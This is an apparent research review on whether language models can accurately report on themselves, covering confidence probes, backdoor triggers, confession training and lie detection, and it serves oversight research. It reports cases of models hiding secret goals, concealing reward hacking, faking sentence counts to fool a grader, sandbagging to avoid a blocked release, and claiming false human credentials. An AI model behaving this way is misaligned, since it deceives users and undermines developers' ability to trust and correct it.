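GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in capability alone can't explain the advantage. More examples wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. But for the older GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 points.

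Another result is harder to attribute to the examples. The training had included only each model's most likely answer, but the models also learned something about their less likely ones. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should predict a 70% probability that the second character of its answer is "a". On such questions, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3.

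After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues also changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour.

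One proposed explanation is that models simulate themselves, computing the word they would write and then a property of that word, all before producing any output. This would explain why they failed on longer replies, since a model can't fit a whole story into the calculation for one token. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or even the length of a reply.

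The failure most relevant to developers was in predicting whether the model would give in to pressure. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama had learned something true about its own behaviour, but it had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting it.

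### A near twin as the outsider

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and learned from different data, so Llama may be better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama simply because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised this objection and looked for outside models more similar to the one being predicted. Their 21 open models had between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters and included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

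They measured each model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure compared the probabilities the model gave to the sentences themselves:

direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English and recorded how strongly it favoured one reply. They then checked how well one model's replies agreed with the direct preferences of every model, including itself. In simplified form, their analysis was

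agreement = a + b × similarity + c × (1 for the same model, 0 for different models)

If models had special access to their own probabilities, c would be positive. Song and colleagues found that b was positive, so a model's replies agreed more closely with the direct preferences of models similar to it, but they found no sign of a positive c. They got the same result when models chose the better next word in a text and when they analyzed only the largest models.

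This test is much stricter than Binder and colleagues', but its null result is weaker than it looks. On the grammar questions, the correlation between a model's replies and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, which left little special access to detect. Comparing very similar models can also hide special access, because if two models give almost the same probabilities, an accurate report about one will also be accurate about the other, whatever its source. Song and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out sentences on which nearly all the models agreed and by including nonsense text in the word test.

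Another problem is that "Which sentence is better English?" is not a question about the model itself. The model could answer from what it has read about grammar, without using the probabilities it gives to sentences.

The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves poorly until they were trained to, and Song and colleagues' models had no such training. Repeating the training with a model nearly identical to Llama in place of GPT-4o would show how much of Llama's 17-point advantage in predicting itself came from GPT-4o being a less similar model.

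### Games that require no report

Models are trained on a lot of human writing about doubt and self-knowledge, so they can produce convincing reports without drawing on their own internal state. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed from animal research instead of using reports. Animals can't describe their doubts, but they can skip a trial when they are unsure.

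In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a difficult question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. The prompt shows how the teammate did on earlier questions. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong, which Ackerman had identified by first testing the model alone.

He then had to rule out that models were passing on questions that merely looked hard. He used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together after removing what other variables can predict. These included the subject, the length of the question and, for science questions, how difficult people had rated them. For models that provide token probabilities, he added the model's own guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer, which is close to a direct measure of how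 hard the question looks.

Many models still showed a significant link between what they knew and what they chose to answer, but it was weak. Across 17 model settings and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Few models showed the link on all four sets. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

Correctness is a harsh standard, though, because a model can be sure and wrong. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

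entropy = −sum over answers of p × ln p

The entropy is 1.39 when a model puts 25% on each of four options, and 0.17 when it puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others. Most of the models that could be tested this way tended to answer when their entropy had been low and delegate when it had been high, and the strongest partial correlation was nearly 0.5. A model can't read its final token probabilities before choosing, so it was presumably using some earlier signal related to them.

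Some models were very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman thinks this may explain GPT-5's poor result. As with refusals, a trained habit can hide a model's sense of its own uncertainty. His controls are also incomplete, because questions that are hard for people are not always hard for language models. Adding other models' success rates on each question would have strengthened them.

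His Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, without its old answer, and learns that the answer was wrong. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so in a neutral version they read that their answer had been lost and that they should choose again. The score is

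(change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version)

If a model changed 55% of its answers in the game and 40% in the neutral version, it would score 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. Some recent models had modest success. A few seemed to use other strategies, but none of the alternatives Ackerman tried could explain the results of the GPT models. The models that did well here were not always those that did well at delegating, so anticipating an answer and judging how likely it is to be right may be separate skills.

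### A rating prepared before anyone asks

Researchers can also test a model's reports by changing its internal state themselves, so that they know what a correct report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic found the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it while the model was processing something unrelated, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Nobody could have identified the concept from the conversation alone. But a monitor that misses about four cases in five isn't much use, and an injected concept is very different from doubt about an answer.

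Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied confidence itself in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They experimented mainly on Gemma 3 27B, one of the company's open models. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, a line break, and then instructions to rate the answer on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If those activations already contain a confidence rating, the model must have computed it before reaching the request.

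They tested this with steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations. They subtracted the average activations for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence ones. Adding the difference raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. Steering worked best at the line break in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 layers, and at the last token of the prompt in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break. Gemma therefore seemed to form the rating right after the answer, store it, and retrieve it when writing it out.

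To check that the stored information was about confidence and not the particular answer, the researchers copied the line-break activations from a question Gemma answered with low confidence into one it answered with high confidence. Gemma's confidence in the second answer fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying in the other direction raised its confidence. Swaps between questions with similar confidence changed its confidence much less.

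Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the model's access to particular tokens. With a shorter prompt, blocking the last token's access to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. With the original prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, perhaps because the rating could also reach the last token through the hundred or so tokens of instructions. They therefore describe this storage as the main but not the only route to a rating.

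The model's stated confidence was more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret stated confidence as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the average token probability did (AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75).

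These experiments are good evidence that an internal state causes the report, but they don't test whether an outsider could judge the answer as well. Gemma read its answer in the prompt, and Kadavath and colleagues note that a model has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from someone else's. Another model that read the same question and answer might evaluate the answer in much the same way. The first line of the prompt also said that Gemma had given this answer before, which may have hinted that a judgement would follow. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense.

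### What the model computes and what it says

A report can come from inside a model and still leave out the most useful information there. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that this is why models are overconfident. They studied three open model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using probes. A probe is a simple formula trained to read a property from activations. If the activations are x1, x2 and so on, a typical probe is

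prediction = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + ...

Training sets the weights w, which define a direction in activation space. The prediction rises as the activations move in that direction.

Miao and Ungar had each model attempt the same questions 50 times to measure how often it got each one right. They trained one probe to predict this accuracy from the activations just before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when they asked it only for a rating.

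Miao and Ungar then compared the directions of the two probes using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has good information about its accuracy but fails to use that information when stating its confidence.

The rival explanation also applies to the first half of this conclusion. The accuracy probe read the activations before Qwen had answered, so it may have detected that some maths problems are hard for everyone. A probe on another model's activations might have predicted Qwen's accuracy just as well, but Miao and Ungar did not test this. Their result shows that Qwen's activations contain information that predicts its accuracy, but not that this information is specific to Qwen.

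The second half needs more than a right angle. Suppose a model has only two activations, and one probe reads the first while the other reads the second. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosine is 0. But if the two activations rise and fall together from question to question, the probes' readings will be perfectly correlated. A graph of people's height and weight also has axes at right angles, and tall people still tend to weigh more. In general, for probes with weights w and v,

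covariance of the two readings = wᵀΣv

where Σ is the table of covariances between the activations. The cosine equals the correlation only if the activations are uncorrelated with each other and all vary equally, which is rarely true in a language model. A cosine near zero is also unsurprising in itself. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in one direction or the other.

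Miao and Ungar recognise part of this problem and report several further checks. They removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. When they removed the ten best confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept between 72% and 96%, depending on the layer. They also looked for the combinations of the two sets of directions whose readings were most strongly correlated. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, and most layers had a maximum between 0.23 and 0.36. These checks support a weak connection between the two signals rather than none.

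Miao and Ungar also found the two directions by subtracting average activations, as in steering. The confidence direction was the high-confidence average minus the low-confidence average, and the accuracy direction was the high-accuracy average minus the low-accuracy average. The cosine between these directions depended heavily on the prompt. It reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that effort on a hard problem gets mistaken for confidence.

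The evidence doesn't fully support the name. The combined prompt told the model to state its confidence and then solve the problem, and the researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had done either. So the change came from what the prompt asked for, not from any written reasoning. The two extreme values also came from different layers. Subtracting averages gave a cosine of +0.26 where the trained probes had given almost zero, so the angle between the "accuracy" and "confidence" directions depends partly on how researchers calculate them.

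Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question, then steered the model's stated confidence towards it. On maths problems, this reduced ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. This shows that the models contained information that could have made their reports much better calibrated. But after steering, the stated number is largely the probe's reading, so it no longer tests what the model would report by itself.

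### Whether the two findings conflict

Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence comes from an internal evaluation of the answer, while Miao and Ungar found that it makes little use of internal information about accuracy. These findings can both be right, because a model could evaluate its answer, store the result and report it accurately even if that evaluation poorly predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence tracks how likely a model is to stand by its answer better than it tracks correctness, which is consistent with this explanation.

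Kumaran and colleagues also found information about correctness in places where steering did not change the rating. A probe can therefore detect information that the model does not use in its report, as Miao and Ungar describe.

The measurements also differed in timing. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a rating after the model had answered, when it could judge a particular claim. Miao and Ungar asked beforehand, when the model could judge only the question and its own general chances of answering correctly. Both teams tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B, whose ECE was 0.06 when it rated finished answers to trivia questions and 0.36 when it predicted its success on maths problems. Because the subjects differ as well, the gap can't be attributed to timing alone, but it would be wrong to treat the two ratings as the same report.

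Researchers could settle this by using one model and one set of questions, and training probes on the model's activations before and after it answers. They could also have a very similar model read the same questions and answers. If the second model's activations predicted the first model's mistakes just as well, the information would be about the questions and answers. If the first model's own activations predicted them better, at least some of the information would be about the first model.

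### A fair outsider for unfamiliar inputs

None of these studies asked a model whether an input was unlike its training data. The evidence on introspection concerns confidence, short answers and grammar, and it may not apply to reports of unfamiliarity. Someone without access to the model's internal state could also guess that an input is unfamiliar from clues such as a recent date or an odd name.

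The experiment with 500 pairs of invented drugs could be adapted to remove these clues. Researchers would flip a coin to choose one drug from each pair, then train one copy of a model on documents about the chosen drugs. The outsider would be another copy, trained on none of the documents but shown which drugs were chosen in some of the pairs. Because the choices were random, this list would not help with the remaining pairs, and the outsider's AUROC on them should be about 0.5. If the first copy scored 0.7 on those pairs, the difference would have to come from how training had changed its own weights.

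They could then look for the cause by asking the first copy whether it had read about a drug while pushing its activations along a familiarity direction like the one Brzezinka found. If its reply changed from "I don't know this name" to "I know this name" while the question stayed the same, the report would depend on that internal signal.

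## How far asking can replace looking inside the model

Asking a model about itself is much easier than experimenting on its activations. But developers could safely replace the experiments with questions only if the model could report what training had done to it, was equally candid in every role, and stayed honest about things nobody can check. If a model lacked this honesty, developers would also need a way to train the model to be honest.

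### Describing a habit learned in training

The best evidence that models can report the effects of training comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to have a particular habit. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions whose target answer was always the riskier option, such as a 50% chance of $100 instead of a guaranteed $50. The training examples never described this as a preference for risk. When the researchers later asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A copy trained to pick the safer options always answered "cautious".

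Researchers trained GPT-4o on long conversations in which it steered another model towards saying "bark" without using the word itself. When asked afterwards which word it wanted users to say, GPT-4o picked "bark" from a list of 100 words more than 90% of the time. The prompt contained no examples of the behaviour, so the answer must have come from the model's changed weights.

Some of this apparent self-knowledge was less specific to the model than it looked. When asked about "my friend Lucy", the risk-seeking model tended to describe her as risk-seeking too, though less so than itself. Adding training examples in which other people made ordinary choices almost removed this effect, even for people who were not in those examples.

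Models can describe some harmful habits as well. Training on a narrow set of bad answers, such as false trivia, can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff caused this in GPT-4.1 and then reversed it with further training. The misaligned models rated themselves significantly more harmful than the original and repaired models did. But *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that the internal patterns behind such self-descriptions are specific to each domain, so a model that describes one habit well may not describe another.

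### A hidden trigger

A backdoor is a habit that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Betley and colleagues trained models to steer users towards "bark" if a made-up region code in the message began with 392, and towards "ring" if it began with 718. They then asked the models whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. Models with the backdoor gave "yes" an average probability of 0.95. Models trained on the same kind of data, but with no link between the code and the word, gave it 0.75.

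This difference is real but not very useful to a developer who asks once. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a trigger. After a "yes", the estimate should rise to

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.75) = 12%.

If the model answers "no", the probability that it has a backdoor should fall to about 2%. But someone who plants a backdoor could also train the model to deny having one, a case Betley and colleagues did not study.

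The models also couldn't identify the trigger. When the researchers asked which region code would make the model want to hear "bark", they got no useful answers. They attribute this to the reversal curse, in which models trained that A leads to B tend not to learn that B comes from A. A developer who suspected a backdoor would still have to find the trigger some other way.

### Behaviour that nobody installed

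Developers most need reports about habits they don't already know of, and these are harder to get. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it, in each academic subject. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour across situations.

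| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its report about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its report about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its report about AI agents in general, after seeing those questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' reports about themselves, after seeing those questions | 0.35 |
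| Average of other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

The last two rows have an advantage because averaging over several models removes noise. The comparison with AI agents in general is fairer because the same model answered both questions. Asking about the model itself never improved the predictions. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger, more recent models did not predict their own behaviour better.

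A poor result for self-reports means little on evaluations where all the models behave alike, because each model has almost no distinctive behavior to report. But in some evaluations of agents, up to about 97% of the measurable variation was specific to the model, and direct self-reports were still nearly useless.

These findings can fit with those of Betley and colleagues, who gave each model one strong habit and asked it which habit it had. Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations an existing tendency would be stronger or weaker. A model might be able to report that it gives in to pressure but not that it does so more often on law than on chemistry. The second report also matters to developers, because it shows them which situations to check for problems.

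### The same model in different roles

A model may be candid in one conversation but not in another. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, told 16 open models to act as various professionals and then asked questions about their expertise, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" Another model judged whether each reply acknowledged being an AI. The table shows the share of replies that did, averaged over four questions and all 16 models.

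| Assigned role | Replies that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Some models in the neurosurgeon role described a medical school and a surgical residency they had never attended. The professions themselves may not explain the difference between roles, because the instructions also differed in other ways. For example, the neurosurgeon had 25 years of experience at top medical centres, while the adviser had helped hundreds of clients.

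The models were arguably following instructions, since the prompt had given them a human biography and nobody asked directly whether they were AIs. When Diep added "Always prioritize honesty" to the neurosurgeon prompt in a separate experiment, disclosure rose only from 22.7% to 26.2%, but telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised it to 66.6%. So the models could disclose what they were, but they usually did not treat a general instruction to be honest as taking priority over the role.

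Instructions can also suppress disclosure almost completely. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that text-based systems explicitly told to hide that they were AIs each disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time.

A developer therefore can't assume that a result from testing a model as a neutral assistant holds for every product that companies build on it. One possible solution is to ask the model for a separate report after the conversation, out of its role and under the developer's own instructions.

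### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write such reports. After answering a user, the model receives a new instruction to list everything the answer should have done, assess whether it did each one, and name any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that was rewarded for breaking a rule can also be rewarded for admitting it.

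OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model had nothing to confess. If the model had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have left about 9% of its violations unconfessed.

In one task, the model had to write a chef's letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which could fool a weak grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, it admitted the counts were wrong. OpenAI used such a grader to reward both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed to nearly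 all of its failures.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) used a simpler method called self-report fine-tuning. The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, to make 770 short conversations in which the user asks whether the previous answer was true and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on these conversations, including the wrong answers, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

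They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective and told it not to reveal that objective. In one task, it had to arrange travel for a group of visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, although these cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had hidden goals. The F1 score for detecting a secret objective was 0 for the original model and 0.98 for the trained one. The trained model falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases without a secret objective. When questioned further, it revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

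The habit of admitting factual mistakes carried over to very different situations, which is impressive. But the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat text it had been given. The model also admitted to the objective whether or not it had achieved it. The result is good evidence that training can overcome an instruction to keep a secret, but not that a model can report a goal stored only in its weights.

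Training a model to report honestly can also change its ordinary answers, as with the deliberate mistakes in this experiment. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by adding a small set of weights to produce the honest reports. Developers switch these weights off when the model answers users, so training them can't affect the normal answers.

### Confessing what the grader can check

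One objection to confessions is that training rewards those the grader rates as accurate, and OpenAI's grader has no list of the model's actual violations to check them against. If the grader is much more likely to detect some faults than others, a model could learn to confess only the faults that are easy to detect.

Suppose a model has subtly tampered with a test. If it leaves the tampering out of its confession, the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If it explains the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the grader will misunderstand and mark the confession down. If the penalty is one point in either case, the model loses an average of 0.001 points by leaving the tampering out and 0.05 points by explaining it. Training would then favour omission, unless the penalty for a discovered omission were more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood confession.

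OpenAI replies that a truthful account with evidence is generally easier to produce than a consistent lie that convinces the grader. This can work even if the grader is easy to fool. If a false account succeeds half the time, the model earns more reward by being honest as long as the grader accepts true confessions more than half the time. The experiment with the chef's letter supports this, because even a weak grader can check the count in a sentence once the model admits that it is wrong.

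This answer is convincing for plain cheating, which is easy to verify once someone points it out, but less so for subtle tampering or for motives. In a later test of models that performed badly on purpose, the models often admitted giving wrong answers but not that they did so to stay below a score that would have prevented their release. Developers could plant subtle faults and reward the model for reporting them, but they would then be relying on the model to report unplanted faults too.

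### When nobody knows the answer

A model could get a perfect score on questions people can check either by reporting what it has learned or by giving whatever answers its graders would believe. These two methods produce different answers only where people are ignorant or mistaken, which is also where developers most need honest reports. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned in such cases "eliciting latent knowledge", after 2021 work by Paul Christiano and others.

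One proposed experiment would study the problem with trainers who speak only English and a model that also understands French. The trainers would train the model to answer questions about French grammar and the literal meanings of French words, which they can check in reference books. They would then ask about the tone of French texts, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad. People who speak both languages would check these answers, but the trainers would never see the results. Good answers would suggest that training on subjects the trainers can check also makes the model honest about one they cannot.

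The model might fail just because it hasn't learned what kind of answer the trainers want. It might answer a question about tone by saying only that "en colère" means "angry". The trainers could therefore also reward plausible-sounding answers about tone, even though they can't tell whether these are true. The model would then have to answer honestly or bluff well. The most important outcome would be a model that was honest about grammar but bluffed about tone, since this would show that checking some subjects is not enough.

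A success would be harder to interpret. Models learn from text that already contains many honest explanations of French, so the model may not need to generalize very far to answer honestly. A harder test might be to train a program that plays the board game Go to answer some questions about its positions and then test it on others, because it would have fewer human explanations to copy.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested honesty under a similar restriction in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They used five situations in which models from Anthropic gave false or evasive answers despite apparently knowing better. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify a method for capturing wireless passwords when asked neutrally, but chose a wrong option when the user wanted to steal a neighbour's password. Another model had learned to follow coded instructions and deny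 knowing about them. None of the methods for improving honesty could use labelled examples from these situations.

Without any intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time. Training them on unrelated examples of honesty raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. So honesty carried over to new situations, but about a third of the answers were still dishonest.

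The models improved least in the situation most relevant to checking their training. One model had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide this goal. Honesty training got it to reveal the goal in 36% of replies, compared with 10% for prompting alone. Li and colleagues reported a much higher result, 0.98, for objectives written in the prompt, but they used a different measure and different models. Wang and colleagues can't be sure how well the model knew its own goal, so some failures may reflect ignorance rather than dishonesty. The models in this study are now old.

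### What good reports can't rule out

Even very good test results would leave three problems. The first is that training shapes a model's reports as well as its answers, so both may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs. A model that mistakes the altered river puzzle for the famous version will get it wrong, and may also state high confidence and confess to nothing, because the same misreading affects its reports. OpenAI found that almost all of its model's missed confessions came from genuine confusion, so a model can be honest and still give a developer no warning.

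The second problem is that rare events barely change an average. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, states 90% confidence in each and gets 9,000 right, so its ECE is 0. If it had deliberately given a false answer in one of those 9,000 cases, still with 90% confidence, its ECE would be only 0.0001.

| | No deliberate falsehood | One deliberate falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.00% | 89.99% |
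| ECE | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score | 0.09000 | 0.09008 |

In a test of this size, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.0024 by chance, which is 24 times the effect of the falsehood. A developer could not detect the falsehood from these scores, even if it concerned the most important answer.

Checking individual answers would not help much either. A developer who checked 1,000 of the 10,000 at random would have a 10% chance of including the false one, and would have to check 9,500 for a 95% chance. A model that lied strategically could be even harder to catch if it lied on a question that people were unlikely to check or unable to answer.

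The third problem is that a model able to recognise tests, as recent models often can, could report honestly during tests and differently in real use. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because a model that did this would pass them all. In terms of the earlier ratio, good reports would be about equally likely whether or not the shaping had worked.

None of this shows that current models lie strategically in their self-reports. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to lie often didn't defend the lie in a separate context. When they quoted a model's own reply and asked it whether the reply contained falsehoods, its answers detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, which honesty training and prompting raised to 0.88. They take this as some evidence that consistent deception may not arise easily by default, but they made little effort to build consistently deceptive models.

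### Looking inside has its own limits

Internal methods don't automatically solve these problems. They require access to activations and weights, which outside researchers often lack. A probe also needs labelled examples, and someone has to work out what its output means. The information a probe finds may still not be specific to the model, as with the probes of accuracy described earlier.

In the situations Wang and colleagues studied, simple prompting and training worked better than internal methods. Steering the models' activations towards honesty and then asking them to identify lies gave an average AUROC of only 0.54, barely above chance. Probes trained to detect true statements did so poorly in two situations that the researchers stopped pursuing them. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that such methods are useless, since probing and steering have already helped in safety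 audits of leading models, and honesty may be unusually hard to detect this way. In one situation, they could detect every lie using a single internal feature of a smaller Claude model.

Lie detectors trained on labelled examples work poorly on new kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples of models being truthful or contradicting what they had said under neutral conditions. They trained Gemma 3 models on half the lie types to classify transcripts as honest or not, and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types in the training data, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, hardly better than untrained models scored when simply asked.

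These detectors judged transcripts and did not use probes, so the study isn't direct evidence against internal methods. But it does show that any method trained on labelled lies may learn what lies look like in one situation instead of what they have in common. The labels were also unreliable. A second check with full information changed about a quarter of them, and a probe trained on the original labels would have learned the same mistakes.

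The study also suggests that some failures of self-report don't involve concealment. The researchers showed models examples in which a star marked the correct option, then gave them a question with a wrong option starred. The models often chose the starred option and gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that whatever produces the explanation may have no information about why the model chose the answer. If so, training the model to be more honest wouldn't help, but changing its activations experimentally might still reveal the cause.

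They also found that models were better at detecting lies when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" This is useful in practice, but the prompts differed in more than how they referred to the model. The first asked for an explanation and a score from 1 to 100, while the second allowed only a one-letter answer.

Rare events are a problem for internal monitors too. If one answer in 10,000 were deliberately false, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers would produce about 100 false alarms for that one falsehood.

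### Comparing reports with internal evidence

Self-reports alone can show that a model distinguishes some of its errors, or some unfamiliar inputs, under the conditions of the test, but not how it does so. A probe can show that a model's activations contain certain information, and changing the activations can show whether that information affects the report. Neither method establishes how the model will respond in situations researchers haven't tested.

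Comparing a model's answers with measurements of its internals can locate a fault that neither would reveal alone. For example, a developer could ask whether a model knows a drug name and also measure an internal familiarity signal like the one Brzezinka found.

| Model's report | Internal signal | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know this name" | Unfamiliar | The report follows the signal, or both rely on the same surface clue |
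| "I know this name" | Unfamiliar | The signal doesn't reach the report, or training taught the model to bluff |
| "I don't know this name" | Familiar | The model is too cautious, is hiding something, or the signal is wrong |
| "I know this name" | Familiar | The model has met the name, or both signals are wrong |

When a model's report disagrees with its internal signal, the developer knows where to investigate. If the model says it knows dimicillin but the signal indicates an unfamiliar name, training the model to report the signal could help. If both indicate a familiar name, more of that training would not help. Both may still be wrong, because the name may closely resemble the names of real drugs. The developer then needs outside evidence, such as a search of the training data or a list of real drugs.

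A second method is useful to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose self-reports miss 20% of faults and an internal monitor misses 30%. If their failures are independent, only 6% of faults will go undetected by both. If the monitor misses every fault that the self-reports miss, that figure will be 20%, and adding the monitor will catch nothing new. A developer can estimate the overlap by planting known faults, ideally of kinds that neither method was trained on.

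Because asking takes little effort, developers can do it for every answer and inspect the model's internals for only some. It makes sense to start with answers that the model marks as doubtful or that disagree with other evidence. But developers should also inspect a random sample of confident answers for which the model reported no problems, since a successful lie would look like one of those.
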